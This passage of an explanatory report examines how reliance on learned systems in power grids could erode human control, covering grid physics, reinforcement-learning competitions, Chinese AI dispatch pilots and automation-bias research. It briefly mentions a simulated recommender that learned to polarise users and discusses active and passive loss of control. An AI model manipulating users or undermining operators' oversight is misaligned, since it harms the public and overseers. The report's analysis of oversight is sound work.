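| Each handover benefits whoever makes it | Companies that keep more decisions in human hands do as well as their rivals |
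| Dependence makes handing back costly | Repeats of Alibaba's one-day test show no growth in lost orders |
| People with altered wants object less | People randomly assigned to personalised feeds for years are as willing as others to switch them off or support limits on them |

Repeating Alibaba's 2019 test, which cut total orders by 9%, would be the easiest of these. If it now cut orders by 30%, shoppers would seem to have become more dependent, though researchers would have to allow for improvements in the recommender since 2019. If the figure were still about 9% after several more years of personalised shopping, the claim that dependence keeps growing would look much weaker, at least for Taobao.

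## Power grids: advice to operators and automatic control

Hendrycks and colleagues compared dependence on AI to dependence on power grids, and power grids now use machine-learning systems themselves. Most advise the staff who run the grid, but in June 2026 one in eastern China stopped hydropower units and changed how several power lines operated.

### What a control room does

Grids store very little electricity, so supply has to match demand from second to second. The frequency of the alternating current shows whether it does. It should stay close to 50 hertz in China and Europe and 60 in North America. If a power station fails, the remaining generators give up some of the energy of their spinning parts and slow down, and the frequency starts to fall at a rate of

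f₀ × ΔP / (2 × H × S) hertz per second

Here f₀ is the normal frequency, ΔP is the missing power and S is the total capacity of the running generators. H is the grid's inertia, the number of seconds the energy stored in the spinning parts could replace the generators' full output. If a 50-hertz grid with 50 gigawatts (GW) of running capacity and an H of 4 seconds loses a 1 GW power station, its frequency begins to fall by 0.125 hertz a second. With an H of 2 seconds, it would fall twice as fast. Solar panels and most wind turbines add little inertia. Long Yun of China Southern Power Grid, one of the country's two main grid companies, says in 经济参考报's *电力如何被调度？* (2026) that falling inertia makes stability harder to maintain.

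Some grid control has to be automatic because no person could react in time. Generators adjust their output automatically, and protective relays disconnect faulty equipment within a fraction of a second. Both follow settings that engineers calculate and test in advance. This kind of automatic control is much older than AI. Control-room operators, called dispatchers in China, work over minutes and hours. They tell power stations to produce more or less, and they re-route power by switching lines.

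Operators also keep every line below its limit and plan for the loss of any one line, generator or transformer, a rule engineers call N-1. Suppose two parallel lines can carry 100 megawatts (MW) each. If each carries 70 MW, neither is overloaded, but if one fails, the other has to carry all 140 MW, so the rule limits the two lines to 100 MW in total.

### Competitions to run a simulated grid

Operators can re-route power in far more ways than anyone can try. In many substations, each line or generator can connect to either of two metal conductors called busbars. A substation with six connections has 2⁵ = 32 different arrangements, and twenty such substations together have 32²⁰, or about 10³⁰.

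The French grid operator RTE started a series of competitions, Learning to Run a Power Network, to see whether reinforcement learning could find good arrangements. Training by trial and error is impossible on a real grid, as *Reinforcement Learning for Electricity Network Operation* (2020) explains, so the entrants used a simulated one. The first competition, in 2019, used a grid with 20 lines and 5 generators. The task, described in *Learning to run a power network challenge for training topology controllers* (2019), was to run the grid for several days in five-minute steps while keeping as much spare capacity on the lines as possible. A program that let the network fail scored zero.

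The score gave more weight to lines that were already heavily loaded. A simple rule with this property gives each line

1 − (load / limit)²

Reducing the load on one line from 90% to 80% of its limit adds 0.17 to the score, while raising the load on another from 30% to 40% subtracts 0.07, so a program scores higher by shifting power from the first line to the second.

Reinforcement learning did best, and the winning team used a form of Q-learning, the method that learned to polarise users in Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation. In the grid task, the reward depended on physical limits, so the obvious way to get a high score was to run the grid well.

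The 2020 competitions used a grid with 59 lines, while the city of Hangzhou alone has 9,517. *Reinforcement learning for Energies of the future and carbon neutrality* (2022) calls the competition results encouraging. But *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Power Network Topology Control* (2023) describes research on real-time control as still in its infancy, and adds that existing methods were often partly tweaked for the competitions.

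European operators have mainly used this kind of research for tools that advise their staff. RTE presented the 2021 competition as a step towards a digital assistant for control centres, according to the reference list of *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025). The Dutch grid operator TenneT has developed GridOptions, a tool that suggests ways to relieve line overloads expected the next day. The operator's staff choose among the suggestions.

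### From forecasts to orders

A learned system can forecast what will happen, recommend an action for an operator to approve, or act without approval. American operators mostly use such systems to forecast. ERCOT runs most of the Texas grid, and its *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) covers forecasting and describes how machine learning could also give operators real-time recommendations. PJM, which runs the largest grid in the United States, concluded from its own trials that the technology's potential "will not be fully realized overnight" (*Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) reports that utilities use AI to forecast demand and decide which equipment to maintain first. *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026) reports that the US Energy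 Department is paying for tools that would go further and support operators in real time.

Companies also use AI to plan networks. China Southern has an agent that drafts a full plan for a local network in ten minutes (Shein, 2026, *China Southern Power Grid unveils AI to plan grids in 10 minutes*). A bad plan can do harm, but engineers have months to find the mistake before construction starts.

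Chinese companies have gone furthest towards automatic control. The first system in the table belongs to a hydropower company, and the others belong to State Grid, China's largest grid company, and China Southern. The sources are *AI赋能电力 如何更好守住万家灯火* (卢, 2026) for the Yalong River; *China Daily* (2025) for Jiaxing; *迎峰度夏，杭州来了位AI调度员* (张, 张 and 张, 2026) for Hangzhou; *Hebei Daily* (2026) for Xiong'an; *Science and Technology Daily* (2026) for Shenzhen; and Xinhua's *State Grid Zhejiang pilots adaptive dispatch system to enhance grid regulation* (2026) for Xinchang.

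| Place | What the system does | Who decides | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yalong River | Forecasts river flow and helps draft operating plans | Staff | 10 minutes' work instead of 1–2 hours |
| Jiaxing | Finds information for dispatchers | Staff | Search time down 30% |
| Shenzhen | Filters alarms and checks switching orders | Staff, after the filter | Under 50 alarms a day for a dispatcher, down from 750 |
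| Hangzhou | Proposes ways to re-route power | Staff | Plans at least half an hour faster |
| Xiong'an (on trial) | Ranks plans for dealing with faults | Staff | A plan within a minute instead of hours |
| Shenzhen | Helps restore power on 10-kilovolt (kV) lines | Automatic system | 1.5 minutes on average |
| Xinchang (pilot) | Orders generators to stop and changes how lines operate | Learned system | Share of local renewable power used up about 32% in a year |

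Xinchang is the clearest case of a learned system acting by itself. On 12 June 2026, hot weather and a surge in solar output made electricity flow backwards through the county's network. The system, which State Grid trained by reinforcement learning, ordered hydropower units to stop and changed the operation of two 35 kV lines and three 10 kV lines, which ended the reverse flow. These are local lines, so a mistake would probably have affected a district or county, not a province. Xinhua doesn't report whether a dispatcher was watching or could have cancelled the orders.

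All these results come from the companies, mostly through state media. The time savings are believable, because software searches and calculates faster than people. The effects on the grid are harder to judge. Xinchang's figure compares one year with the previous one, so it may partly reflect weather, new lines or changes in local demand. In Hangzhou, State Grid reports 18.2% more supply capacity but doesn't say how it measured the gain or how much came from the AI system.

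*China Science Daily* (2026) describes a proposed framework for gradually giving language-model agents more authority in power grids. Separate assistants would first handle demanding tasks, then assistants on different desks would cooperate, and finally a layered group of agents would run dispatch from end to end while people supervise. Every stage includes N-1 checks, equipment limits and a way for people to take over. Others in the industry expect people to keep making the key decisions for a good while, according to 经济参考报's *迎峰度夏迎来“AI调度员” “AI+能源”加速落地应用* (2026).

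### How advice can become control

A dispatcher who has to approve every order can still lose control in practice. Suppose several lines fail in a storm. In Xiong'an, the dispatcher gets a ranked list of plans within a minute, while working one out by hand could take hours. She can approve the first plan, or leave people without power while she checks it herself. Most people would approve it, and if the first plan works twenty times in a row, they will probably look less closely the next time.

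These tools save time in large part by doing checks that people used to do. A dispatcher in Shenzhen needed about 30 minutes to check a switching order, and the AI system does it in little more than ten seconds. If she still spent 30 minutes checking each order herself, the company would save no time. The alarm filter also hides roughly 700 alarms a day from her. If only one in a thousand mattered, she would miss an important alarm about every day and a half. *Science and Technology Daily* gives no error rate for the filter.

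This is less dangerous than it sounds because checking a single arrangement is fairly easy, even though finding the best of 10³⁰ is hard. A separate program can calculate how power would flow and reject any plan that overloads a line, even if nobody understands why the AI system chose it. Xiong'an's system runs a safety check on every instruction, prompts a person for confirmation and keeps a log. In Sichuan, staff compare AI forecasts with other algorithms and with days of similar weather, and a second, independent system has to confirm the main calculations.

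These checks miss mistakes in data that both programs share, and they can't show that a safe plan was the best one. They are also likely to be weakest during long droughts or weeks with little wind and sun, when they matter most, because models have few examples of such conditions to learn from. The climate scientist Chen Deliang says these extremes are the most dangerous situations for an energy system and the ones where AI most easily goes wrong. Logs don't always help afterwards either. An expert told Wilden that most American utilities could not reconstruct what information an AI system had used, what it had done and why.

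### Evidence on automation bias

Psychologists call the tendency to trust a machine's advice over other evidence "automation bias". Few published studies examine grid operators who use learned systems, so the best evidence comes from similar work.

In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor instruments in a simulated cockpit, some with a computer aid that was usually right. Students with the aid noticed 59% of the problems it missed, while students without it noticed 97% of such problems. Many students with the aid also followed wrong advice that their instruments contradicted. A 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey found the same bias in experts and concluded that training and instructions do not reliably prevent it, though trained operators may still do better than students.

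In a 2014 analysis of 18 experiments, Onnasch and colleagues found that more automation improved people's routine performance and reduced their workload, but they coped worse when it failed. This drop in performance during failures was most likely once automation went from analysing information to choosing an action. If this also holds in control rooms, much of the risk would come with the step from forecasts to recommendations, even if an operator must still approve each one.

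The best-known case from a real control room involved ordinary software. On 14 August 2003, the alarm program at FirstEnergy, a utility in Ohio, stopped working without anyone there noticing. The operators took the lack of alarms to mean that all was well, even after other companies phoned about problems. About two hours after the program failed, a blackout hit some 50 million people in the United States and Canada. Misplaced trust was only one cause, as American and Canadian investigators also blamed overgrown trees and poor oversight of the regional grid.

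People can also lose skills that they no longer practise. In 2025, researchers in Poland reported on doctors who had begun to use AI to find growths during colonoscopies. Before AI was introduced, the doctors found growths in 28.4% of examinations. Afterwards, they found growths in 22.4% of the examinations they did without AI. The study wasn't randomised, and other changes in the clinics may explain some of the fall.

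Grid companies are better placed than those clinics to deal with the problem, because many already train staff on simulators. A company could have its dispatchers handle a few simulated faults each month without the AI system and record how long they take. If they got slower from year to year, the company would know that they were losing the ability to take over.

### Steering demand through consumers

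Software can also affect a grid by influencing when customers use power. If many people turn on appliances at once, demand can jump faster than operators expect. In July 1990, British demand rose by about 2,800 MW after the penalty shoot-out in England's World Cup semi-final, when millions of viewers got up and many put the kettle on. Personalised feeds may cause fewer such surges than television, since viewers finish their videos at different times.

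Grid companies now deliberately try to shift demand. A "virtual power plant" is a group of batteries, chargers, air conditioners and similar devices that an operator can coordinate like a single power station. In Shenzhen, the AI system forecasts where lines will be overloaded, and its forecasts trigger requests to the companies that run these plants. At a charging station in Chengdu last summer, drivers could earn 2 or 3 yuan (about $0.30 or $0.40) for each kilowatt-hour they fed back from their cars at busy times. They did this manually, but the plan is for AI to schedule it within limits that drivers set.

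At the end of 2025, China had 470 virtual power plants that could adjust up to 16.85 GW of demand, according to 卢. That is about 1.1% of the record national demand of 1,551 GW in July 2026, so these systems can help when the grid is strained but are far from controlling the country's electricity use. They change what people do through payments and automatic settings, which don't require people's preferences to change.

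Advice that helps one customer can overload the grid if everyone follows it. Suppose a grid has 2,000 MW to spare at 1 a.m., and an app tells drivers that this is the cheapest time to charge. If 500,000 cars start charging at 7 kilowatts each, they need 3,500 MW, and the grid is 1,500 MW short. If the app spreads them evenly over four hours, they need only 875 MW at a time. An app that learned from past prices to save each driver money would not automatically spread them out, because those prices date from when few drivers used it. The restaurant recommenders that Weng and colleagues simulated crowded diners into the same places for a similar reason.

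Since 2022, Britain has required new home chargers to wait for a random time of up to ten minutes by default before they respond to a signal such as a price change. Drivers can override the delay. With this delay, demand from the cars in the example would rise by about 350 MW a minute instead of all at once.

In a 2020 *PLOS ONE* study, *How weaponizing disinformation can bring down a city's power grid*, Raman, AlShebli and colleagues modelled what might happen if someone deliberately sent people in Greater London false offers of a discount for using electricity at the busiest time of day. They asked people whether they would act on such a message or pass it on, then used the answers to simulate how it might spread among friends. In the model, the extra demand could cause blackouts across the city, but only if the grid was already heavily loaded.

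The result depends on how quickly operators and the authorities respond, and on people doing what they said they would do in a survey, which they often don't. Nobody sent such messages to real customers, and in the model human attackers, not a recommender, misled people. But a feed that ranks posts by predicted shares could spread a false discount offer because people find it useful, as its score doesn't depend on the state of the grid.

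### How grids differ from feeds

Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, borrow a definition from safety engineering in which a system is safe while it stays within set constraints, and people have lost control when it no longer does. This definition works much better for power grids than for recommendation feeds.

| | Grid | Feed |
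|---|---|---|
| Measure of success | Frequency, voltage and supply to customers | Usually clicks, viewing time and return visits, which the company chooses |
| Limits | Ratings for each line and transformer | No agreed limit on changes in what people want |
| Independent protection | Relays disconnect faulty equipment, whatever the dispatch software orders | Nothing comparable |
| Legal duties | Detailed technical standards | General duties, such as China's ban on leading users into addiction |
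| Sign of failure | Often visible within minutes | May take years to detect, if anyone looks |

A learned system in a power grid can do more sudden harm than a recommender system, but people have a much better chance of noticing that it has gone wrong. A dispatcher who disagrees with an AI system can point to a line that would overload, whereas a Douyin engineer who suspects that a ranking rule is making people want worse things has no comparable measurement, and the metrics the engineer does have may be improving.

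Two plans for running a grid can pass every safety check and still treat people very differently. In Xinchang, the system stopped hydropower units so that the network could take more solar power. Stopping some of the solar panels instead might have kept the lines just as safe, but different owners would have lost income. When power is short, someone also has to decide which districts to cut off first. A grid needs rules about fairness for these choices as much as a feed does.

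Barrett and colleagues point out that an AI system can work exactly as trained and still create a hazard. They distinguish active loss of control, where a system undermines human control, from passive loss of control, where people stop overseeing it in any meaningful way. A tired dispatcher who approves every plan is an example of passive loss of control.

### Rules for AI in grids

The European Union's AI Act classifies AI systems as high-risk if they are intended as safety components in the supply of electricity. Companies must design these systems so that people can oversee, override and stop them while staying aware of automation bias. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027.

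The act may not cover the most important systems. Its preamble describes safety components as systems that protect infrastructure but are not needed for it to function. A program that detects dangerous overloads seems to fit this description, but a dispatch system that the grid needs in order to run might not, even though its failure would be worse.

The main rules for grid operation in North America come from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) and apply whether or not a company uses AI. Operators need a NERC certificate and must assess the state of their grid at least every 30 minutes. In the United States, fines can exceed $1 million a day for each violation. A company can't escape these duties by blaming its software. But *AI Change Management for Utilities*, an article by the consultancy Ampyx Cyber, suggests that the security rules may have a gap, because a supplier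 can update a model and change how a tool behaves without changing anything the utility has to record.

NERC's newest proposals address AI as a consumer of electricity and would apply to data centres and other computing sites that use at least 50 MW, according to *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* (Walton, 2026). NERC and PJM each sent proposals on such sites to the federal energy regulator in November, according to *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026). These sites can disrupt the grid. In July 2024, a fault on a Virginia power line led data centres to switch to backup supplies almost simultaneously. Simple protective settings, which involved no learning, caused the switch. Demand on the grid fell by about 1,500 MW, and operators had to reduce generation to restore the balance.

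In September 2026, New York's regulator began an audit of utilities' AI use that cites "growing dependency" on AI as a risk (Walton, 2026, *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’*). Utilities must report twice a year on how they use AI and what kind of model each system relies on, with the first reports due within 60 days (The News International, 2026, *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use*). These reports would show a regulator where to test whether staff could manage without the systems, though they don't measure this themselves.

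China's 2022 provisions on recommendation algorithms apply to internet information services, so they don't govern the dispatch of power. A 1993 regulation requires dispatchers to issue orders according to set rules and power stations to carry them out. The plan for AI and energy that four government agencies issued in April 2026 mainly encourages companies to use more AI. In the Chinese systems described here, human approval seems to depend largely on the companies' own procedures, which they can relax as they come to trust the software. At an industry forum in November, an energy executive argued that greater reliance on algorithms calls for clear authorisation, human oversight and accountability in daily work.

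### Whether a learned system has taken over a grid

No public investigation has found that a learned system caused operators to lose control of a power grid. When Spain and Portugal lost power in April 2025, European experts traced the collapse to voltages that rose too high and disconnected one power station after another. This failure of conventional control shows that operators can lose control of a grid within seconds without any AI involved.

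In December 2015, hackers took control of systems at three Ukrainian power companies away from the operators and cut off about 225,000 customers while staff watched. Crews restored power within hours by going to the substations and switching the equipment by hand, which was possible because the equipment still had manual controls and the crews knew how to use them. A company that hands dispatch to software would keep the same protection only if it kept manual controls and staff who could use them.

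The lack of reported cases is fairly good evidence that no learned system has caused a large blackout, because blackouts lead to investigations. It is weaker evidence against smaller failures. If the system in Xinchang gave a bad order and a dispatcher reversed it a minute later, hardly anyone outside the company would hear of it.
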